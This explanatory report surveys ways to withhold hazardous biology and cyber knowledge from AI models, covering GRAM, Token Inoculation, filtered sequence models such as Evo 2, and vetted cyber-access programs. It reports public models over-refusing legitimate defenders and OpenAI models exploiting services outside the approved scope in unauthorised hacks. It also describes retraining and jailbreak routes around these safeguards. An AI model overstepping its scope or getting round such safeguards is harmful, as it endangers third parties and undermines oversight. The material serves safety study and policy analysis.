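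The larger models also recovered less of the removed material when retrained. The test's design partly explains this, because the attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject, while the ordinary training text grew about a hundredfold. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more data would recover more.

At 5 billion weights, GRAM's performance on virology was unexpectedly high and doesn't fit the trend. The team traced this to a change in its procedure. In the smaller runs, the way the team combined updates from different batches had weakened the modules' learning, so it had shown them the hazardous text three or four times as often. At 5 billion weights, the team fixed the procedure but kept the extra repetition. In a check at 200 million weights without the extra repetition, the fix raised GRAM's ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio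 on removed subjects almost unchanged.

The explanation is convincing, and the error did not make the removal look better than it was. But the team ran the 2-billion and 5-billion models only once each, and the virology result it plotted for GRAM is a guess at what the right settings would have produced. The largest model's results are therefore weak evidence of how well GRAM preserves knowledge for vetted users.

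### Token Inoculation

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, instead leave the hazardous knowledge in the shared weights and train the model to use it only when a special marker is present. They call this method Token Inoculation.

They start with a finished chat model and continue its training on biology papers, inserting the marker before each sentence whose hazard score exceeds a threshold. The score depends on whether the sentence is closer in meaning to laboratory manipulation, such as gene editing, or to clinical medicine. They then fine-tune the model on hazardous questions, training it to give the hazardous answer when the marker comes before the answer and to refuse when the marker is absent.

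The company's server controls the marker. The server would leave it out for the public and could insert it at the start of the model's answer for a vetted account, which would give vetted users a less restricted version of the public model.

On a model with 14 billion weights, this reduced accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 79.2% to 17.9%. The average score on general biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training, without the marker, reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to 1.9% but cut the average on the other subjects to 47.9%, because the model also refused many harmless questions.

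In a separate test that ran the model as a company would, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 80.4% with the marker and 10.1% without it. Typing the marker into a question made the model refuse slightly more often. It made another model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, refuse nearly everything, including 99% of general-knowledge questions. This doesn't weaken security, but it suggests that a marker's effects are hard to predict.

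The public version still refuses some ordinary questions and gives out some hazardous information. Without the marker, the 14-billion-weight model refused about a quarter of ordinary virology questions. When Lee and colleagues had the model write out its answers instead of choosing from a list, at least one of three AI judges found actionable detail in 6.9% of its responses to WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 45.0% for the original model.

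Lee and colleagues argue that keeping hazardous knowledge helps a model refuse dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones. They varied how many of the hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data were correct, and the models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing selectively, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. They did not test a filtered model, so the result does not show that filtering makes selective refusal impossible. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models did learn to refuse selectively.

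### What a leak would expose

Token Inoculation produces a single set of weights that contains the hazardous knowledge, so a leak exposes that knowledge. An attacker who runs the leaked model can insert the marker where the company's server does, and could also train the refusals away. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover an adversary who has the weights, and that an open-weight release would need other defences.

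With GRAM, the damage depends on which weights leak. A thief who copies the core and the modules can turn every module on, so separating them gives no protection. With only the core, the thief has to teach it the missing subjects, as with a filtered model. LoRA provides similar protection, with the advantage that the frozen model never trained on text labelled as hazardous. In either design, a stolen module or adapter file matters if the thief can also get the matching core.

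The protection therefore requires the developer to delete the modules from the public copy, because switching them off leaves them in the files. This conflicts with the main saving in running costs, which comes from using the same servers for the public and vetted virologists. Those servers need the modules, so a thief who copies the whole system gets everything. Separate servers for the public would be safer, but the developer would again be running two versions of the model.

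Even the core alone offers limited protection. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that O'Brien and colleagues' retraining attack on a filtered language model would cost less than $100 in computing for an attacker who already had suitable data and knew how to do it. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM resists a small attack about as well as filtering does, so there is no reason to expect it to resist a large one better than filtering does.

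The designs also differ when nothing has leaked. Under Token Inoculation, a jailbreak could still extract the hazardous knowledge, because the weights that serve the public contain it. Lee and colleagues tested an attack in which a user types the marker, but there are many other ways to attack a refusal. GRAM's switches are outside the text the model reads, so a prompt alone can't turn on a module. An attacker would also have to break into the system that sets the switches.

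### Limits of the evidence

The subjects in the GRAM experiment are fairly easy to tell apart, but a company would want to remove some of virology while keeping immunology and vaccine design, which use many of the same facts. Cloud and colleagues note that removing one ability may unavoidably harm another that depends on it, and Roland and colleagues agree that a clean separation may be impossible with any method. Their score for ordinary text might not reveal such harm. Web pages and code make up about 99% of that text, so even a serious loss in immunology would barely change the average.

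Cybersecurity is difficult for a different reason. The cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, while the core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Switching off the module makes the model worse at predicting security papers, but a capable programming model might still find a flaw in software by reading the code.

No one has shown that the separation in GRAM survives post-training, which Roland and colleagues say could strengthen or erode it. If the developer post-trains with the virology module on, for example, some of the module's knowledge could move into the shared weights. If it post-trains with every module off, the shared weights will change and the module might no longer work well with them. Token Inoculation has an advantage here because Lee and colleagues applied it to models that had already been post-trained.

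The results for gradient routing and GRAM also measure loss rather than performance on real tasks. The two can differ considerably, as they did in Glarou and Jaggi's retraining attack. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP. Roland and colleagues used larger models but did not report results on such tests.

The largest GRAM model has 5 billion weights and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, less than a fifth of what O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their models. Roland and colleagues have not tested the method at frontier scale or in a commercial system. They expect putting it into production would take significant work and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid.

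## Biological sequence models and restricted pathogen data

Developers have gone furthest with hazard filtering in models trained on biological sequences instead of text. Such a model processes DNA as a string written in an alphabet of four letters, or a protein as one written in about 20, and learns to predict missing letters. It picks up patterns that make a sequence work in nature, so researchers can use it to estimate a mutation's effects or generate new sequences to test in the laboratory. Filtering sequences is also simpler than filtering text. Public databases record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can remove a whole group of viruses without training a classifier to recognise dangerous biology.

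### Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight DNA model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California. In *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026) describe training it on 9 trillion letters of DNA. They included viruses that infect bacteria but left out those that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, because anyone would be able to download the model and they didn't want it to spread the ability to design human viruses.

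The exclusion seems to have worked as intended. Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses, according to ScienceBlog. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that the model produced only random DNA when the researchers prompted it for such viruses. Evo 2 is still useful for some work on viruses. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes how researchers used it and other models to design viruses that attack the bacterium E. coli and might lead to treatments for resistant infections. Sixteen of the designs, about 5.6%, worked in the laboratory. Vaccine researchers get much less from the model because the team removed the viruses they study.

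She can download Evo 2 and train it on those viruses herself, and so can an attacker. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tried this with the version with 7 billion weights. Using four Nvidia H100 processors, they trained the model on 110 of the 122 genomes of harmful human viruses they had collected, and kept the other 12 for testing. As a control, they trained another copy on viruses that infect bacteria.

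The first measure was perplexity, roughly the number of letters a model is choosing between at each step. DNA has four letters, so blind guessing scores 4. On the 12 unseen genomes, the original Evo 2 scored 3.83, the control 3.73 and the model trained on human viruses 3.55. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The human-virus model scored 2.16 on the 110 genomes it had trained on, but much of that improvement is probably memorisation.

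The second test was whether the model could pick out mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. None of the versions had trained on that virus. Given one mutation that helps and one that doesn't, the model trained on human viruses would rank the helpful one higher 59% of the time. The original and the control did no better than chance (50%). EVEscape, a tool built for this task, reaches about 80%.

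Retraining therefore restored some of the lost ability, but an attacker interested in immune escape would do better with EVEscape. Black and colleagues also had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the ability came back. To save computation, they cut the stretch of DNA the model could read at once from a million letters to 4,096, which may have lowered its scores. They did not test whether the retrained model could write viral genomes, the ability that most worried Evo 2's developers.

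### Filtering in protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) compares protein models trained from scratch with and without viral proteins. A team from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups trained the models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein models.

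The narrowest filter removed families of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of about 50 million sequences. The second removed all viral families that infect eukaryotes (0.26%), and the third removed every virus (0.88%). The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, for a total of 4.8%. The team trained the largest model only with the two widest filters.

Filtering hardly changed the models' predictions on non-viral proteins but worsened those on viral proteins, especially in larger models. One test compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Between the smallest and largest model sizes, the unfiltered model's average score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the score of the model trained without viruses rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two scores rose by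 0.232 and 0.231.

Filtering mostly reduced performance on one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. This was the only family in which the team could be confident that filtering had made the largest model worse at ranking mutations. In the influenza family, the score fell by just 0.018. ESM-2 models are weaker than other protein models on viral proteins, so they probably had little ability to lose on most families. Filtering a model like this would give a developer worried about pandemic flu hardly any protection, although a model that was better at flu might lose more.

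The results favour narrow filters. In the model with 650 million weights, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the error on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. The narrower filters had little effect on the model's performance on viral families that stayed in the training data.

The team then trained the filtered models on the sequences the filter had removed. The largest model matched the unfiltered model's error on viral proteins after 12 to 20 hours on one H100, which cost under $80 and used less than half a percent of the computation in its original training. It recovered its ability to rank mutations with about half that retraining or less. Glarou and Jaggi found the reverse order in language models, where the error on medical papers recovered well before the ability to answer medical questions. Cheap retraining is therefore more worrying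 for the sequence models, because it restored an ability that researchers use.

The cost rose with model size, and the researchers think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They trained each model only once and didn't test whether any could help someone cause harm. They also left out the cost of finding the relevant sequences, which is reasonable for this experiment because most are public.

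A virologist can use the same procedure to make a specialist model. If an $80 training run is enough, the developer doesn't need to supply one, but the virologist still needs the data.

### Restricting new pathogen data

Governments could try to control that data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposed restricting "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data". Most biological data would stay open, and legitimate researchers could apply for access to the rest, as they already do for sensitive health records. In remarks quoted by Newsmax, co-author Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University objected to posting such data where nobody can track who downloads it.

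News coverage has linked the proposal to more than 100 researchers, but according to a companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), they endorsed the more general idea of controlling data to prevent harmful uses of AI. They did so in connection with a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. A much smaller group wrote the two papers and devised the detailed scheme, which has five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what a model could learn from the data.

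| Level | What a model could learn | Main controls on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| 2 | How animal viruses cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Accredited identity and a hardware key |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, inside a secure computing environment |
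| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening before access, inside a secure environment with closer monitoring |

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules. The lead scientist on a project would classify the data before collecting it, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also cover private laboratories, which many American biosafety rules do not cover.

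Level 1 covers plain sequences, while the examples at levels 3 and 4 mostly link a sequence to its effects, such as experiments showing which mutations help a virus evade antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues base the higher levels on the assumption that such measurements are especially useful for training dangerous abilities, because a virus's behavior in a body is hard to predict from its genome alone. But they acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and that the scheme would need revision if larger models made this routine.

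The protein study partly supports restricting viral data. Its models had to train on a viral family to become good at predicting that family's proteins, so keeping the data from an attacker would make a difference. (Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook worked on both this study and the companion paper.) But the team also trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the data rules would not restrict. Its average score for ranking viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. An attacker without the viral data could therefore use the non-viral measurements as a partial substitute.

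Outbreaks are another difficulty, because scientists need to share data quickly and widely. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That makes sense for the response, but each outbreak would permanently move some of the most useful data out of the restricted set, because published data can't be made secret again.

### Letting vetted laboratories train the specialist model

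For the two highest data levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system that holds the data. They would run their code there instead of downloading the data, and reviewers would check anything they wanted to take out. OpenSAFELY in England already gives researchers access to health records this way.

A vetted laboratory could use such a system to build its own unfiltered model. It would bring an open filtered model, such as Evo 2, into the system, continue training it on the restricted data, and run the resulting specialist model there. This is branching, except that the laboratory does the extra training instead of the developer. The developer maintains a single filtered model and doesn't have to decide which virologists to trust.

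Bloomfield and colleagues say the system should block the export of weights trained on highly hazardous data and protect against extracting the data from the model. The laboratory therefore might not get to keep the model. A vaccine team could take away approved results but would have to return to the secure system for each new prediction. That might be tolerable for a planned study but very frustrating for a team that wants to try hundreds of small changes a day.

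Existing systems have not handled large AI training runs, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect some runs to need special computing clusters. They want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. Branching may need only modest computing power, at least for models with a few billion weights. An approved virologist could repeat the protein team's largest retraining run in a day on one processor, and most of the expense would be security and staff.

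### NTI's four risk levels

The new specialist model would need its own access rules. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written by Carter and Butchello (2026) for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, proposes a set of such rules. It sorts models into four risk levels and distinguishes two kinds of access. Users can either receive the full model, including its weights, or send requests through an API to a copy run by the developer or another host.

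| Risk level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Trained on sequences from many kinds of organism, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
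| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogen genomes and validated with new data on what their variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The host confirms that a user is identifiable and legitimate by checking an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. If the user also needs a reason for access, the host requires stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or government identification. The host then looks for evidence of a link to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. For a specific project, the host checks documents such as a grant and may contact a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that make DNA to order often go further for sequences resembling pathogens and ask a biosafety officer to sign off.

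API users face lighter checks because the host can watch for unusual patterns of requests and keep its safeguards in place. Someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and pass the model on. Carter and Butchello recommend that licences at levels 3 and 4 forbid sharing, but the host has no direct way to detect a breach.

A filtered model and its specialist counterpart could belong at different risk levels. A model that a laboratory trained on restricted data about dangerous viruses would probably be at level 4. The laboratory could offer API access to other researchers who have a good reason to use the model, so they would not need to repeat the training.

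ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, may be the closest existing example of a filtered model paired with an unfiltered one. The company released a smaller version, ESM3-open, after removing viral sequences and those of officially listed dangerous pathogens and toxins from its training data. It offers ESM3 itself through an API. If the API model was trained on the missing sequences, the two models differ in knowledge as well as access. However, Carter and Butchello don't mention any special check for virologists.

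Evo 2 is harder to place. As a general DNA model, it resembles the level 2 example, whose weights should go only to identifiable users. Excluding human viruses is a reason to rate it lower, but Carter and Butchello rate a model higher for generality and for new designs tested in the laboratory, and the bacterial viruses made with Evo 2's help are such designs. Under their rules, the Arc Institute might well have had to ask people to register before downloading the model.

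Academic laboratories have little incentive to add that step. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a February 2026 blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that promotion committees reward scientists for releasing code and weights openly but rarely credit managed releases. A laboratory would also have to pay to host the model for years. Carter and Butchello heard similar concerns in their interviews, and they want funders to provide cheap hosting and shared platforms.

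### When the weights and the missing data are public

Anyone can download Evo 2, and Black and colleagues retrained it on publicly available genomes. The protein team also used public data. The *Science* proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not have prevented either experiment. Registration rules for future models would not help with Evo 2 either. Carter and Butchello expect that once a developer has shared every part of a model, some version of it will always be available.

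In this situation, filtering mostly stops people who use the model unmodified. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering as a way to slow or deter attackers, not block them. The remaining barrier is largely the skill to assemble the sequences and run the training, and GovAI warns that AI systems that write and run code could help with both. An attacker may not need all the missing data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research in which filtered models retained some harmful knowledge that common techniques could recover.

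The lost-knowledge objection is also weaker here because a virologist with some programming help can restore much of what the filter removed without anyone's permission. Vetted access to an unfiltered version would save her time but give her little that an unvetted person couldn't get.

Restricting new data could change this gradually. If future measurements of what makes a virus spread are much more informative than those already published, a model trained on them in a secure environment would have abilities that nobody could recreate from public sources. But some of this material is already public. To score the immune-escape test, Black and colleagues used public measurements of how mutations in the COVID-19 virus affect antibodies.

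A developer can better protect a filtered sequence model by keeping its weights private and offering it through an API, even when the missing data are public. An attacker then can't retrain it unless the API lets customers add their own training data. Some APIs allow this, and Carter and Butchello recommend monitoring that service too. A legitimate virologist couldn't retrain the model on her own computers either, so the developer would have to provide a specialist version or let her train one under supervision.

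## Access programs for cyber defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic already give vetted cyber defenders help that the public can't get, in most cases a less restricted version of the public model. OpenAI has also begun to give its defenders' versions extra cyber training, and Anthropic has reportedly withheld such training from some public models. But neither company appears to have paired an unfiltered model with a public one that was never trained on hacking material.

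Public models refuse some legitimate requests from cyber defenders because much defensive work looks like an attack. Security teams write exploits, which are code that uses software flaws (vulnerabilities) to break into a system, to find out which flaws are serious and whether a patch works. They also pay people to break into their own systems (penetration testing). An attacker or a defender could ask a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By August 2026, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

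### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the model was the first OpenAI had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity and the first it had directly trained to identify vulnerabilities. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity, and OpenAI warned that they might affect legitimate security work. People who verified their identity would meet fewer obstacles, and a few organisations could get more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI still prohibited all users, including vetted ones, from stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission.

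In April, OpenAI added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in security. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a further-trained version of the public GPT-5.4. It refused fewer requests and, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), could examine a compiled program for malware or flaws without the source code.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes sample answers from each level of access. In one example, a user requested an exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. A user with an ordinary account might see a warning that the chat had been flagged and an invitation to apply for trusted access. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 would refuse and offer safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For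 a vetted user, GPT-5.5 wrote a vulnerable practice server and a working exploit.

The next request was to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 declined, even for the vetted user. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to find and attack weak points on the site, then tested it on the practice server and broke in.

OpenAI said that its safeguards still blocked vetted users from stealing credentials, hiding or keeping a foothold in a system, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. But a request involving a live website may look the same whether the site belongs to the user or to a stranger. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI therefore relied on stronger identity checks, monitoring and limits on approved uses.

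OpenAI also said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. The two models therefore had much the same knowledge.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers of Daybreak, a wider cybersecurity program it started in June, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

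| Access | Model | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Public model with safeguard classifiers | General use, including some security help |
| Daybreak Blue | Public model without the cyber classifiers | Finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Model with further cyber training | Developing exploits, advanced vulnerability research, authorised attacks to test a system |

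Daybreak Blue is a less-restricted version of the public GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's developer page lists as its underlying model. But turning off the classifiers made almost no difference for the riskiest requests, because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse them.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of requests such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them on an ordinary account and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new model for Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its refusals.

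OpenAI chose advanced and risky requests for the test, so the 2.0% does not mean that Daybreak Blue users are refused 98% of the time. TechRadar goes too far in describing the test as covering the requests that defenders usually make. The limits still bother some users. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays complaints that Daybreak Blue leaves researchers at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

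One of OpenAI's sample requests shows how much more a Daybreak Red user can ask for. The request was for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Of the versions OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Cookies can keep a person logged in to a website, so thieves use them to take over accounts. In May, OpenAI had said it still blocked credential theft, among other things, for vetted users. Presumably the difference is whether the user has permission to take the cookies, which the model can't check from the request.

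OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown flaws and build exploits, but the gains in skill were uneven. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits but did worse on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports. On a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns, the public model did best. In August, Daybreak Red users probably benefited mostly from the model refusing fewer requests.

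### GPT-6 Cyber

The gap in skill seems to have widened with the current version, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced on 5 November 2026. It is a security-tuned version of the public model GPT-6 Astra, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), and at first only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI claims that the tuned version outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

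ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's test results. On a website penetration testing evaluation, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the targets, compared with 32% for Astra. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. Astra under Daybreak Blue refused them all, so the second result doesn't measure what Astra knows.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability as Critical, the top level of its risk scale. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that Astra had already reached that level by September. The public is therefore using a model that is very capable of hacking, though OpenAI restricts who can use that ability. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

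Making a specialist copy this way resembles branching, except that OpenAI starts with a model that already has most of the relevant ability instead of a filtered one. Someone who stole Astra's weights wouldn't get the benefit of the final specialist training, but would still have a strong hacking model after training away its refusals.

A model that refuses less can also cause damage by attacking something the user never asked it to. OpenAI's models were involved in several unauthorised hacks over the summer, and the company trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of one of them. In OpenAI's tests without a special deployment prompt, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a drop from about one failure in 18 tests to one in 1,400.

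### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that secure important software through a program called Project Glasswing. Only about 40 organisations were getting access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while OpenAI was expanding its program to thousands of individuals. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that this would bring the total to around 200.

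At this stage, the public had no version of Mythos and used a weaker model, Claude Opus. Everyone outside the vetted group therefore went without Mythos's better programming and scientific reasoning, as well as its hacking ability. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release.

### Fable and Mythos

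A week later, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were ready. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and upgraded the Glasswing organisations to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic says that the two are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos 5. The Hacker News (2026) likewise describes them as "split not by capability but by a layer of safety classifiers". The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is less accurate, because it suggests that Fable 5 was a different, weaker model.

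The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When they flag a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data. Anthropic says Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest.

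With Opus 4.8 as a fallback, a defender whose harmless question triggers a classifier still gets an answer, though the quality of that answer is less clear. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. CyberScoop calls the model's dual-use cyber capabilities impressive, though not unique, and quotes Anthropic's finding that it was "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview".

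The arrangement depends on the classifiers because Fable 5's weights contain everything that Mythos 5's do. The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks in Anthropic's tests, which did not try to evade them. Bug bounty participants then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of request, and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing such jailbreaks entirely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them.

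Using one model makes it easy to offer different users different permissions. Anthropic planned to give some biologists Fable 5 with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. A developer using separate filtered models would need another capability profile for those biologists, but Anthropic only has to change which classifiers run. It also charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so vetted users paid no premium, whereas Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested a fivefold price for their specialist model.

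### Claude Security and the Cyber Verification Program

After the models were suspended in June and later returned, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's results to people who could not use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how this works in Claude Security, a tool for business customers. The customer selects code for Mythos 5 to scan, and the tool lists vulnerabilities with their type, severity and a suggested fix. A person has to approve each patch. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit, and any further work on the patch uses whichever models the customer already has.

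Anthropic also planned to put Mythos 5 inside other companies' security products, where users would receive a specific result such as a patch or an alert. This suits a hospital that wants its software repaired and does not need an exploit. It is less useful for penetration testing or analyzing unfamiliar malware, where an investigator has to keep asking questions. An attacker can also use a vulnerability report to find weaknesses. Anthropic says customers use Claude Security on code they own, but it did not explain in its August announcement how it checks ownership.

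Security teams that need to work with a model directly can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Until August, it offered reduced safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less capable model lines. Anthropic then announced wider permissions on those models and said access to Mythos would follow. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the program now covers Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and future models.

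An applicant's post on bubbles.town describes Mythos 5.1 as identical to Fable 5.1 but with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, again states that Fable and Mythos "are the same underlying model". Both versions of 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

Fable 5.2 still doesn't help with penetration testing or exploit writing, and Opus 4.8 answers those requests. But Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. If both claims are right, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary. Better classifiers can therefore restore some help to defenders who never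 apply for vetted access. With a filtered model, a developer can't do this without more training or a library.

### Opus 5 and the missing cyber training

Anthropic has also released public models whose underlying hacking ability may be weaker. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the company said it had deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from Claude Opus 5, as it had from Opus 4.8. Among the leading companies' models, these are the closest to a public version with reduced dangerous abilities.

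Anthropic's approach with Opus 5 still differs from hazard filtering. Anthropic reportedly left out extra training in security skills, but Quartz does not report that it removed security manuals, vulnerability reports and published exploits from the training data. These are easy to find on the web, so Opus 5 may well have been trained on them.

Opus 5 became better at cybersecurity anyway, as a by-product of its broader improvement. In Anthropic's tests using OSS-Fuzz, a project that looks for bugs in open-source software, it found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But it turned its findings into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

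Opus 5 is attractive for defenders because it finds flaws well but is much worse at exploiting them. This is less reassuring if attackers can write the exploits themselves or give the findings to another model. It is also unclear how much of the gap in exploit writing between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 came from Opus 5's missing cyber training. Anthropic presents Mythos as its more capable class of model, so Mythos 5 might have written more exploits even if both had received the same training. Testing a copy of Opus 5 with that training would settle the question.

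The near tie at finding flaws supports Greenblatt and Shlegeris's doubt that separate models would work for hacking. Filtering might weaken a model's hacking skills more than Anthropic's approach did, because it would also remove accounts of known attacks. But it would have to leave in the ordinary code that the public model needs for programming.

The weakness may also be temporary. With its safeguards off, Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, rediscovered 81.3% of the vulnerabilities in another Anthropic test, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, which is available only to vetted users. It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld cyber training from Opus 5.5 as well, but the company now requires vetting for its advanced cyber capabilities. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic uses Opus 5 as the fallback for biology but keeps the older Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, perhaps because Opus 5 is too good at finding flaws.

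### Users and results

OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. That fits its April announcement of an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but the figure doesn't show how many have Daybreak Red. Anthropic's figure of roughly 200 organisations covers Glasswing in June, and its August announcement gives no number for the Cyber Verification Program. The companies' figures aren't directly comparable, partly because an organisation can have many users.

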